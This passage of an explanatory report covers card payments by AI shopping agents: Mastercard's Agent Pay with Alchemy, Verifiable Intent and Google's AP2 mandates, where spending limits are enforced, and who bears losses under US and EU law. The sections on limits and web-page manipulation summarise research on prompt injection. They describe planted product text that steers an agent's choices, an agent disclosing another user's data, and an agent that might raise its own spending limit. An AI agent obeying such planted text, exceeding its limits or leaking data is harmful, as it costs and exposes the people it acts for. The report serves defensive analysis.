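Those transactions show that the system works with particular banks, but other cardholders in those countries may not be able to use it. As of the end of 2026, there is no public list of participating issuers by country, so a cardholder outside the US would have to ask her bank whether her card is eligible. Even if it is, she also needs a registered agent and a shop that allows the agent.

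Local law can also limit what the agent may do. Some places, including the European Union, require two forms of identification for many online payments. There, Mastercard requires agents to get consent for the merchant, amount and purchase details of each transaction. For a delayed purchase, the agent must verify the cardholder beforehand. A woman in Paris might therefore have to approve a particular coat from a particular shop before going to bed. A general instruction to buy any waterproof coat under $100 might not be enough.

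## How spending limits are enforced and permission is recorded

A payment token identifies an agent and the card it may use, but the user also needs to control how much the agent spends and where. Neither Mastercard nor Alchemy has said publicly whose software enforces the September option's spending cap, retailer restriction and approval step. This matters because a limit is reliable only if something other than the agent can refuse the payment.

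### Four places to put a limit

The simplest place to set a spending limit is in the agent's own instructions. If a user tells her agent to spend no more than $120, a capable model will usually comply. But it might leave out shipping when it adds up the total, or follow instructions planted in a web page, an attack called prompt injection. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for proving that an agent has permission to pay, is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker.

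Alchemy's software can enforce a spending limit if the agent can get the card details only through that software. If Alchemy requests Agent Pay's one-time codes on the agent's behalf, it can refuse when the amount is too high. However, it can check only the purchase details the agent declares. An agent could request a code to spend $90 at one shop and then try to use it for $300 at another. The developer also has to prevent the agent from changing the settings, because an agent that can use the developer's Alchemy API key might be able to raise its own limit.

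The network and the issuer receive the amount and the merchant's name from the merchant's side of the payment, so the agent can't misstate either. The network or the issuer can decline a $300 payment regardless of what the agent told Alchemy. But a limit on each payment doesn't stop an agent from making ten payments, and some businesses, such as hotels, can charge more than the issuer first approved.

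Apart from the agent, only the shop reliably knows what is in the basket. It can refuse an order for the wrong item only if it has a record of what the user allowed, and an ordinary checkout form has no field for that record. The shop also has less reason than the bank to turn down a sale.

| Where the limit is | What it can cover | Can it stop a misbehaving agent? | Status for the Alchemy option |
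|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Anything the user can put into words | No | Available with any agent |
| Alchemy's software | The amount and shop that the agent declares | Yes, if the agent has no other way to get the card details | Unconfirmed, though Alchemy's Visa product has spend controls |
| Network or issuer | The actual amount, shop and type of business | Yes | Likely but unconfirmed |
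| Shop | The items in the basket | Yes, if the shop has the user's terms and checks them | No public evidence |

The network or the issuer probably enforces the cap and the list of retailers. An authorisation message carries the information needed to check both, and Mastercard can already restrict a token to one merchant. The approval step has to come before the payment, so it more likely runs in software from Alchemy or the agent's developer.

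### How Verifiable Intent records permission

A spending cap at the bank doesn't prove that the user chose it, and the shop can't see it. Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to provide a signed record of the user's terms that shops, banks and networks can all check. The overview of the specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), describes a chain of digital credentials with up to three layers:

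- **Layer 1 links the user to her card.** A credential provider, which could be the bank that issued the card, signs a statement with her email address, the last four digits of the card and the public key of her phone or other device. The statement lasts about a year.
- **Layer 2 contains the user's terms.** Her device signs them with its private key. If the agent will act alone, the terms include the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
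- **Layer 3 describes the purchase.** The agent signs the final basket and price when it is ready to buy. This layer lasts about five minutes.

A bank or shop can follow the chain from the credential provider to the agent, because each layer except the last can contain the key needed to check the next one. If someone changes the limit from $120 to $1,200, the user's signature no longer matches. If another agent tries to use the permission, its signature won't match the key the user approved.

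The user must also use a biometric check, such as a fingerprint or face scan, to confirm that she intends to pay, according to the FIDO Alliance, the standards body behind passkeys. This makes it harder for an agent to sign its own permission, but it doesn't protect a user who approves terms without reading them.

### Approving a basket or delegating in advance

Verifiable Intent has two modes. In immediate mode, the user reviews the exact basket and price, and her device signs them. The agent only passes on the signed approval, so the record needs just two layers. The approval is valid for about 15 minutes. Mastercard's example is an order for three tennis balls at $5.99.

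In autonomous mode, the user signs a set of conditions and the agent chooses the products. The user might ask for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop, and the agent could then pay without the user seeing the basket first. This permission can last from 24 hours to 30 days.

A longer permission suits an agent that is waiting for a sale or a restock. But if someone steals the agent's private key, they can use the permission until it expires or somebody blocks the card. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample permission lasts one hour.

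The September option offers a similar choice between approving each purchase and setting limits beforehand. This similarity doesn't show that it uses Verifiable Intent, because an app can ask for approval without creating a signed record that others can check.

### A simplified record

The following example is invented. A woman wants running shoes in size 9. She lets her agent spend up to $120 in total, including shipping, at either of two shops. The agent proposes two models, and she approves both. Three days later it buys one of them from Shop A for $99, plus $9 for shipping. With the technical fields removed, the record might look like this:

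| Layer | Signer | Contents | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | Her email address, a Mastercard ending in 4242, and her phone's public key | 1 year |
| 2 | Her phone | Shop A or Shop B; one pair of model 101 or 102 in size 9; no more than $120 in total; the agent's public key | 7 days |
| 3, for the network | Agent | Pay Shop A $108 from the card ending in 4242; basket code 7F3A | 5 minutes |
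| 3, for the shop | Agent | One pair of model 101 in size 9, at $99 plus $9 shipping; basket code 7F3A | 5 minutes |

The basket code is a hash of the shop's final order. It appears in both parts of layer 3, so if someone attached the payment to a different basket, the codes would no longer match.

Layer 2 names particular models because software can compare product numbers exactly but can't reliably decide whether a pair counts as "comfortable running shoes". Mastercard distinguishes conditions that software can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptive fields that only provide context, such as the product's name, brand, colour and size. The record could therefore include an instruction to buy size 9 that no check enforces.

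AP2 can limit a purchase to one size by using a product number specific to that size. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* gives a sample permission for a pair of gold sneakers, in which the product number identifies the women's size 9 version, so a shop that compares product numbers will check the size too. But before the user signs, the agent has to turn "running shoes in size 9" into a list of product numbers. If it lists a hiking shoe by mistake and the user doesn't notice, the hiking shoe becomes a permitted purchase.

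To reduce this risk, AP2 requires a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user the terms before she signs them. Ordinary software, not a language model, has to run this screen, because otherwise a compromised agent could show her a limit of $120 while she signed one for $1,200.

A checker must reject an advance permission that contains a condition it doesn't recognise, as Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) point out in *Verifiable Intent*, an independent proposal to add new kinds of condition. Ignoring the condition would let the agent do more than the user had allowed. However, a legitimate order can fail because a shop's software is out of date.

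### How the Agent Payments Protocol uses the record

AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap a great deal. Both use a digital credential format called SD-JWT, and both call a signed statement of permission a mandate. Verifiable Intent specifies how to record and verify the permission, while AP2 also assigns duties to each company in the purchase. Fourez describes Verifiable Intent as aligned with AP2 but able to work with other protocols. AP2 is separate from Mastercard's Agent Pay and Alchemy's AgentPay.

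AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the items and the shop, and a payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the card. Either can be open, containing the user's conditions, or closed, describing one final purchase. Older articles use different names because version 0.1 had intent, cart and payment mandates, according to documentation from FARIGATE, a product that checks agents' payments.

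An advance permission for the running shoes would work as follows:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. The woman reads them on the trusted surface and approves them with a signature.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the contents and the price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket.
4. The credential provider compares the payment mandate with the woman's conditions, as does the card network if it takes part. If everything matches, the credential provider releases a payment credential, such as a token.
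5. The shop compares the basket with the checkout mandate, then requests payment.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential is for this basket.
7. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

The comparison in step 4 happens before the credential is released, so an agent that tries to overspend never gets a usable token for the purchase. This is safer than giving the agent a card number and trying to catch mistakes later. The companies also have to make these comparisons with ordinary code rather than a language model, because an attacker might be able to manipulate a language model into approving a payment.

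This process works only if the shop can exchange signed data with the agent. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol has an optional extension for this. Once both sides agree to use it, the *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) requires the shop to sign the price and the items, and the agent's platform to supply signed mandates to complete the order. If an agent types a token into an ordinary checkout form, neither side sends signed data, so the shop has no mandate to compare with the basket.

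### What each party sees

If Shop A saw the complete record, it would learn where else the woman might buy her shoes and how much she was willing to pay. Verifiable Intent withholds these details through selective disclosure, which gives each party only the fields it needs.

For each field that the user may want to hide, the software computes a hash from the field and a random value, and the user's device signs the hash. The agent shows Shop A the field containing Shop A's name, along with that field's random value. Shop A recomputes the hash and confirms that it matches the signed one. It can't discover Shop B's hidden name by hashing the names of likely competitors, because it doesn't know the random value for that field.

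Under AP2, the shop receives the checkout mandate, and the credential provider, the network and the shop's payment processor receive the payment mandate. Her $120 limit is in the payment mandate, so the shop doesn't need to see it. This is useful because a shop that knew her limit might raise its price to match.

The network's copy shows a $108 payment to Shop A and a basket code but doesn't list the items, so even with the signed record the network can't tell whether the purchase was running shoes or boots. If the woman later disputes it, her bank may have to get the basket details from the shop or the agent. AP2's designers say an automated way to retrieve them would be valuable, but version 0.2 doesn't include one.

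### Four purchases under the same permission

The table compares two checks on four purchases that the woman's agent might attempt instead of the permitted $108 order. In the card check, the network or issuer applies a $120 limit per payment and a list containing only Shop A and Shop B. In the basket check, the shop compares the order with the checkout mandate.

| Attempted purchase | Card check | Basket check |
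|---|---|---|
| An approved pair from Shop A for $112, plus $14 shipping | Declines, because the total is $126 | Passes, because the shop and the item are correct |
| An approved pair from Shop C for $100 | Declines, because Shop C isn't on the list | Refuses, if Shop C performs the check |
| Walking boots from Shop A for $90 | Approves | Refuses, because the boots aren't on the list of products |
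| An approved pair from Shop A for $108, with a hidden subscription | Approves the first payment | Refuses, if the signed basket includes the subscription |

An agent that compares only the $112 price with the $120 limit, leaving out shipping, will approve this order. The issuer catches the mistake because the shop requests $126. If the shop charged for the shoes and the shipping separately, both payments would be under $120, and only a running total would show the excess.

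AP2's payment mandate would also catch the $126 order if every company reads the limit in the same unit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition uses 100.50. Its longer sample follows the definition and uses 20000 for a $200 limit. A $120 limit is correctly written as 12000, and a developer who misread that number as dollars would let the agent spend $12,000.

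The card check blocks Shop C because the list names particular shops. The spend controls that Alchemy announced for Visa cards in June are less precise because they restrict the agent by merchant category. A rule that allowed all shoe shops would also allow Shop C. Even a list of names could fail on online marketplaces, because the bank may see the marketplace's name instead of the seller's.

If the agent buys the wrong item, the issuer can't catch the mistake, because an ordinary authorisation doesn't normally list the items. The payment mandate has the same weakness. The shop can catch it only if the permission lists product numbers and the shop checks them. Otherwise the woman might find out only from the receipt, after the agent has paid.

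Suppose Shop A adds a hidden subscription to a running club, which is free for the first month and then costs $15 a month. The first payment is still $108, so the issuer has no reason to decline it. The basket check may catch the subscription because AP2 doesn't allow extra items. In the specification's example, the user permits one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket that contains the socks and both pairs of shoes fails. A basket with the running club would fail for the same reason, even though the first month is free.

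However, the check covers only what the shop puts in the basket. A dishonest shop could leave the club out and mention it only in small print. The token is then the next defence. If it works only once, the network or issuer should reject the first $15 charge. A $120 limit on total spending would also block the charge, which would bring the total to $123. But a reusable token with a limit of $120 per payment could let the shop collect $15 every month. The woman could still use the signed basket as evidence that the shop hadn't listed a subscription.

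An agent could also make a permitted purchase twice. AP2 forbids it from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the earlier attempt. That rule relies on the agent's software to comply, although AP2 treats agents as potential attackers. The credential provider, network and payment processor may reject a second purchase, but the specification doesn't require them to. If none of them did, the agent could buy a $108 pair from each shop and spend $216. A running total at the issuer or a prepaid card with $120 on it would prevent this.

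The Alchemy option's spending cap and retailer restriction can probably stop the $126 order and the purchase from Shop C. The boots and the subscription are harder to catch if the option relies on ordinary checkout forms. The user's best protection against them is to require approval before checkout, provided that she sees the shop's actual basket, because an agent that has confused boots with running shoes may repeat the mistake in its summary.

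### Draft standards and live payments

Verifiable Intent was still a draft, version 0.1, in spring 2026. Mastercard published the specification and sample code on 5 March, and the last change in the public repository was on 20 April. Fourez wrote at the launch that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay "in the coming months". There is no public confirmation that Mastercard has done so, or that the Alchemy option uses Verifiable Intent.

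Several payment processors, including Adyen, Checkout.com, Fiserv and Worldpay, endorsed Verifiable Intent at the launch. Their statements mostly describe what it could do, and none mentions a live purchase that used it. In *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*, Pico (2026) calls it and two other protocols "live in production". But the only Mastercard transaction in the post is an agent's payment with HSBC in Hong Kong, and Pico doesn't say that it involved Verifiable Intent.

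The FIDO Alliance, a standards body, is working on the same problem. Google has contributed AP2 to the alliance. In late April 2026 the alliance chartered a working group on authentication for agents, according to *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), a vendor's presentation. The group has workstreams on verifiable user instructions, agent authentication and trusted delegation for commerce. If it produces a common standard, a shop may be able to check permissions from many agents without building a separate system for each card network.

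That work was far from finished when Mastercard and Alchemy made their announcement. The next day, Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the basic question of who or what is behind an agent's transaction, and how anyone could confirm it, remained unresolved. His organisation would benefit if the answer were a new standard, but the card industry has recognised the same gap.

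EMVCo, the technical body that manages the standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for feedback. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2 October 2026) reports that the framework would let the companies in a card payment find out what the consumer authorised, information that merchants, issuers and networks "don't routinely exchange" today. So two weeks after the Alchemy announcement, a bank that received an ordinary card payment from an agent usually still had no record of the user's instructions.

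### What a valid record can't prove

Even a perfect record shows only that the agent had permission. Suppose Shop A sells model 101 for $119 and Shop B sells the same pair for $80. If the agent buys from Shop A, the shop, price and product all meet the woman's terms and every signature is valid, but she has overpaid by $39. The agent may have searched badly, or a web page may have steered it towards the more expensive shop.

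AP2's designers accept this limitation. Their list of threats includes an attack that makes an agent choose a harmful product or a poor deal. They rely on the user's conditions to limit the damage and don't assume the agent will choose well. Tighter conditions give more protection but leave the agent less to do. For example, a user who approves one product at one price from one shop avoids most bad choices by the agent because she has already chosen what to buy.

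The record also doesn't show that the agent is reliable. The same valid signature could come from a well-tested agent or from one that regularly orders the wrong size. According to Pico, section 9.2 of the Verifiable Intent specification leaves room for an "agent attestation", a statement about the agent from another party, and a companion document acknowledges that the specification doesn't measure how trustworthy an agent's behaviour is. Pico's post advertises Commit, a product intended to fill that gap, so its account is worth checking against the specification. The public overview is consistent with Pico's account, however. Mastercard promises evidence that an agent stayed within the scope the user delegated, but makes no promise about the quality of the agent's decisions.

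Circumstances can also change after the user signs. Borthwick and Msebenzi give the example of an agent with valid permission to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. They propose conditions that an outside party would have to confirm at the moment of purchase. In a simpler case, a shopper buys running shoes herself on Tuesday and forgets to tell the agent. The agent may then buy a second pair on Thursday, with a signed record that she allowed it.

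## What happens when an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose the woman who asked for running shoes receives $90 walking boots. If Shop A accepts returns, she can send them back and lose little more than the postage. Purchases that can't be returned, such as a non-refundable flight or a final-sale item, are harder to resolve. Someone has to bear the loss: the user, the shop, the bank that issued the card or the company that runs the agent.

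Mastercard did not tell Sataua who would pay if an agent bought something outside its instructions. It said that when people use its agent payment products, "the protections you value in a card purchase today would be the same". When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorised purchase, it referred to Verifiable Intent, its signed record of what the user allowed, which it said could help resolve a dispute.

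Existing card protections are strongest when a thief spends the money or a shop fails to deliver, and much weaker when the cardholder's own agent orders the wrong thing. The table compares four cases for a US consumer credit card. Its last column is inferred from general law and card practice, because the Alchemy option has no public dispute terms.

| What went wrong | What the limits can prevent | Loss that may remain | Who probably bears it |
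|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request | Payments over the cap or to other shops | A wrong item from a permitted shop | The user, unless the shop takes it back |
| A web page manipulates the agent | Payments over the cap or to other shops | An unwanted or overpriced item, or leaked personal data | Unsettled: the user if the purchase counts as authorised, the bank or the shop if it counts as fraud |
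| A thief takes over the agent or its token | Large payments and payments to other shops | Purchases within the limits until someone blocks the token | The bank or the shop |
| The shop fails to deliver | Payments to shops not on the list | The price of the order | The shop, or its acquirer if the shop has gone bankrupt |

### Why an unwanted purchase can still be authorised

US law protects credit card holders against "unauthorized use". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines this as use by someone other than the cardholder, without "actual, implied, or apparent authority", that gives the cardholder no benefit. Apparent authority means, roughly, that the cardholder's own conduct led others to believe she had given permission.

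The statute behind this rule, published on GovInfo, limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Online, the limit is often zero. Under *Comment for 1026.12* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, the bank can't charge the cardholder anything for an unauthorised internet order placed using only the details printed on the card, because it has no means of identifying the user.

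The same commentary has a less generous rule for people who lend their cards. If a cardholder lets a relative or coworker use her card and that person exceeds the authority she gave, she is liable for the purchase unless she has already told the card issuer that the person may no longer use the card. So if the woman sent her brother for running shoes and he came back with boots, she would owe the $90. The result would probably be the same if an agent bought the boots.

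Arguing that the rule covers people, not software, might not help her. If the agent is only a tool, she arguably made the purchase herself, just as if she had clicked on the wrong product. If the "person" is the company that runs the agent, she gave that company authority when she linked her card. She would have a stronger claim if the agent had kept buying after she told her bank to cut it off. Telling only the agent, or deleting its app, may not be enough.

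A signed record of a customer's terms gives her only limited protection. Suppose it lists two models of running shoe and the agent buys boots. The record is good evidence that the agent broke her terms, but she may still be liable under the rule on exceeded authority. The record would be more useful in a complaint against the agent's provider. If the agent had put the boots on the list by mistake and she had signed without noticing, the record would count against her.

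Her bank could still absorb the loss, since the law does not require an issuer to hold a cardholder liable. In mid-2026, CoinGecko described regulators as undecided on how the rules for authorisation and chargebacks apply to agents. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). That is one official's view and does not change the current rules.

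### Credit, debit and prepaid cards

A separate regulation covers debit and prepaid cards. It may apply to the September option, because neither company has said what kind of card the option uses.

| | Credit card | Debit or prepaid card |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with permission exceeds it | The cardholder is liable | The cardholder is "fully liable" |
| A thief makes purchases | At most $50, and often nothing online | $50, $500 or more, depending on how soon the cardholder reports it |
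| The goods never arrive | Federal law gives the cardholder a way to dispute the charge | The debit rules have no equivalent, but the card network's chargeback rules may help |

The phrase "fully liable" comes from the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, which uses the same example of a family member or coworker. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits how much a cardholder can owe after a theft. If she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, she owes no more than $50. If she reports it later, she can owe up to $500. If she also leaves a fraudulent payment on her statement unreported for more than 60 days, she can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented it.

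Suppose the woman discovers on Monday that a thief has used her debit card to spend $60. The thief spends another $300 on Friday, and she tells the bank on Saturday. She could owe $350 ($50 for the first purchase and $300 for the second) if the bank shows that a report by Wednesday would have stopped the second one. With a credit card she would owe $50 at most. Mastercard's zero-liability policy often protects cardholders more than the law requires, but it covers only unauthorised transactions, so it would not cover the boots.

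Protection also depends on who holds the card and what type it is. If a developer's business holds a credit card and the agent spends from it, the $50 liability limit still applies, but most other credit card rules cover only consumers. A prepaid card can offer weaker protection, because US rules let the issuer withhold the limits on liability until it has verified the owner's identity.

### When the agent misreads the request

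A spending cap and a list of retailers don't stop the agent from buying the boots at Shop A. If the shop refuses a return, a chargeback is unlikely to succeed. Card disputes usually depend on whether the cardholder authorised the payment and whether the shop supplied what it promised, and Shop A supplied what the agent ordered.

US billing-error rules lead to a similar result. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* (2018) covers goods that the consumer or her designee did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The woman would have a better case if Shop A had advertised the boots as running shoes, because the mistake would then be the shop's. She could also complain to the agent's provider, but software companies commonly exclude such losses in their terms, and few people would sue over $90.

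There is no good public figure for how often agents buy an item that contradicts a clear request. Experiments have instead measured how agents choose between acceptable products, and the results suggest agents can shop badly without breaking any limit.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The researchers varied the products' order, ratings and prices, and the use of nudges, which are cues meant to steer a buyer. These changes shifted human participants' choices by 4 to 10 percentage points. Some shifts among the models exceeded 90 points, enough to take a product from almost never being picked to being picked nearly every time.

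Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Thirteen of the 17 models showed a significant preference for cheaper products, which most shoppers would welcome. The effect ranged from 15 points for OpenAI's o3 to 34 points for GPT-4o Mini. The risk comes from giving one cue too much weight. A shop that buys fake reviews could win a large share of sales from agents that rely heavily on ratings.

Instructions may not correct these habits. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers asked agents to pick a good product in a mock shopping app. Telling the agents to ignore where products appeared on the page did not reduce the effect of position much. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price, but position still mattered.

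Agents can also stop looking too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which businesses send proposals to customers' AI assistants. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the least biased result, in a scenario about hiring a contractor, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. In such a market, a seller might gain more from replying quickly than from lowering its price.

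An agent could overpay just because the cheaper shop replied slowly. The user would have no grounds for a dispute, because the order met her terms.

These experiments used older models than those in common use in late 2026, and no real money was at stake. Newer models may choose better. The results are a better guide to which mistakes to look for than to how often today's agents make them.

### When a web page manipulates the agent

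A dishonest seller can make an agent buy the wrong thing by planting text that the agent reads as instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Researchers have tested this attack against AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports attacks on an AP2 shopping agent that researchers built with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced. In one attack, text in product descriptions changed how the agent ranked the products. In a second, a direct request led the agent to disclose another user's data while it was retrieving payment credentials. The first attack works before anyone signs the purchase, so the signatures are valid even though the seller has influenced the choice.

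Google's newer version of AP2 fixes some earlier problems but still has this weakness. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) analysed version 0.2 and demonstrated attacks covering all eight threats it rated as high-risk. It concludes that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand. Aviv built a testbed because there was no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so the results show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial service with its own defences. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) proposes a defence for AP2 against such attacks.

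Limits still restrict what an attacker can gain. If the woman has allowed only Shop A and Shop B, a scam website can't take her payment, however persuasive its hidden text is. An attacker would have to get the text onto a permitted shop's pages, perhaps through a customer review or marketplace listing. A short list of retailers may protect her more than a low cap, although including a marketplace with thousands of sellers would weaken that protection. Spending limits don't protect her address, her emails or anything else the agent can read.

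Who pays is less clear when a seller tricks the agent than when the agent makes an honest mistake. The CFPB's commentary on credit cards counts a transaction as unauthorised if a person obtained the card through fraud "or otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud". The cardholder could argue that a seller who tricked her agent into ordering initiated the transaction through fraud. The seller would probably reply that her own agent placed the order and that she received the goods.

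The debit commentary is narrower and mentions only a person who obtained the means of payment through fraud or robbery. A debit card user therefore has a good argument if a web page tricks her agent into revealing its token and a thief then spends the money. A 2021 answer in the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* supports this argument by treating a consumer who was tricked into sharing account details as not having "furnished" them. Her argument is much weaker if the agent itself paid a dishonest seller.

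Either way, she has to show what happened. The seller can delete the hidden text within minutes, and the agent's provider may hold the only copy of what the agent read. Six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, called in September for agent purchases to carry an auditable record from the customer's request to the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). A signed mandate alone would not show what happened in a prompt injection case, because it records what the user allowed but not the web page that misled the agent.

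### When a thief takes over the agent or its token

A thief who steals a token for one purchase at one shop can do little with it. If the token is reusable and has no cap on total spending, the thief could keep buying from permitted shops until someone blocked the token.

The law is fairly clear when a thief makes the purchase. The thief has no authority from the cardholder, so the cardholder owes at most $50 on a credit card and often nothing. The shop usually bears the cost of online card fraud, but the bank usually does if it authenticated the cardholder. It is unclear how this applies to agentic tokens, since agents often can't complete the normal authentication step.

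Theft may be harder to prove if the thief takes over the whole agent, because the payment would then carry a valid token and a valid signature from a registered agent, like any genuine purchase. A bank must conduct a reasonable investigation before it holds the cardholder liable. The CFPB's suggested steps include comparing the disputed purchases with her usual spending and checking where the goods went. A delivery address in another city would still be strong evidence of theft. Unusual spending would be weaker evidence, because an agent's purchases may not resemble her own.

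Some issuers have tried to prevent the problem before a purchase is made. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with a credit card number the customer has given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The six banks that asked for an audit trail also warned about agents that collect card details and type them into websites, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Agent Pay's tokens are meant to avoid this practice.

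### When the shop fails to deliver

Mastercard's statement that existing protections carry over is most reassuring when an order never arrives. If the woman's shoes don't come, she can ask her bank for a chargeback as usual, and it makes little difference whether she or an agent ordered them.

US credit card law gives her two more options. She can report a billing error, generally in writing and within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. According to the CFPB, she doesn't have to contact the shop first. Alternatively, she can bring any claim she has against the shop against the bank instead, but she must first have tried to settle the matter with the shop, and she can't claim more than she still owes on the purchase. This second option also has limits based on the price and where the sale took place.

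Debit card users have less legal protection than credit card users. Only the credit card rules let people recover money for goods that never arrived, according to *Disputed Territory* (2020), a post from the credit union trade association NAFCU. Someone who gives an agent a debit or prepaid card would rely mainly on the card network's chargeback rules, which the network can change.

An agent can still complicate a simple case, such as a missing parcel. If delivery notices go to the agent's own inbox, as they would with AgentCard, the user might not notice that the parcel is missing until after the deadline. If the agent entered the wrong address, the shop may have delivered as agreed, in which case the user would probably bear the loss, as they do when the agent picks the wrong product.

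Limits don't help much against a permitted shop that takes the money and sends something inferior. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market with this problem. Buyer agents see the advertised quality and the price, but they learn the true quality only after paying. Until then, they have to rely on sellers' ratings and, in one version of the market, warranties. A human shopper has the same difficulty, but she may recognise a brand or remember a bad experience that she never thought to tell her agent about.

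### Rules in the European Union

Under the EU's main payments law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, the bank has to show that it authenticated the payment correctly, and a record that someone used her card is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone stole her card, or all of it if she was grossly negligent.

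PSD2 has no direct counterpart to the US rule on people who exceed their authority, so whether a payment for boots counts as authorised could depend on the bank's terms and national law. A European user may have a better argument than an American one, but the outcome is uncertain.

The directive also requires strong customer authentication for many online payments. The payer must provide two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone), and something she is (such as a fingerprint). For an online purchase, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and recipient. Many payments under €30 are exempt. If the bank fails to require strong authentication when it should, the payer generally bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently.

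A general instruction to buy suitable shoes may not be enough in the EU. Even if the user approves a payment of exactly €108 to Shop A, the agent could still buy the wrong size, because the authentication covers the payment and not the goods.

Two other European rights could help. PSD2 allows a refund of some authorised card payments if the payer did not approve an exact amount and was charged more than they could reasonably have expected. More importantly, EU consumer law lets people cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The woman could therefore return the boots even if the payment was fully authorised, though she might have to pay the postage. This right doesn't cover some of the most expensive mistaken purchases, such as flights, hotel bookings for fixed dates and made-to-order goods.

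The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new regulation and a third directive. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. Because the new rules include a transition period, PSD2 still governed these payments in late 2026. The agreement strengthens refunds for customers tricked by criminals posing as their bank, but these refunds would not obviously cover an agent misled by text in a product listing.

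### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

In April 2026, American Express went further than Mastercard by announcing Agent Purchase Protection, which is meant to cover charges caused by an agent's error. Luke Gebb, its head of innovation, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that American Express would pay if, for example, a customer asked for green shoes and the agent bought a non-refundable red pair. In mid-2026, CoinGecko found no equivalent guarantee from Visa or Mastercard.

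The protection has several conditions, which American Express set out in *The next generation of commerce*:

- The customer has a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express a record of the request that the customer authenticated.
- The purchase differs from that request.
- The customer has first tried to return the item, where that is possible.

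If a claim succeeds, American Express's protection covers the full price and other reasonable costs caused directly by the error. This is in addition to the normal dispute process. American Express may refuse a claim if nobody can objectively verify the request, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of wording that can't be verified. A request for running shoes in size 9 should qualify, but a request for comfortable ones might not. The company can also change the terms at any time.

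In the earlier examples, the terms would probably cover the boots, even if hidden text on a web page caused the error, because the customer did not ask for boots. They would probably not cover the $119 pair that another shop sold for $80, because that purchase matched the request, even though it was a poor choice.

American Express can make this promise more easily than Mastercard. It issues many of its own cards as well as running the network, so it can decide to absorb a loss itself. Mastercard would have to persuade thousands of banks to pay such claims, require them to do so in its network rules, or pay for the protection from its own revenue.

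In April, American Express's Agent Purchase Protection was still a plan, with full terms to follow. The company's first agent integration came in November with ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's system for paying through an agent, which also supports Mastercard and Visa. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that American Express extended the wallet to more cardholders in December and that purchases keep the card's benefits and protections. It is unclear whether those protections already include Agent Purchase Protection.

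Approval at checkout reduces the need for such a guarantee, because the user can reject the boots before she pays. But if she misses the mistake, her position is weaker because she approved that exact basket. The same trade-off applies to the optional approval step in Mastercard's September option.

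## Where stablecoins and very small payments come in

The purchases described so far don't need a blockchain. When an agent buys running shoes with a card, the money reaches the shop through the same banks as in any other card sale. Blockchains matter more when an agent pays an online service a few cents, or less than a cent, for a single piece of data. Card fees make such small payments impractical, so several companies, including Mastercard and Alchemy, have built other ways to make them.

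### Why a blockchain company is involved in a card purchase

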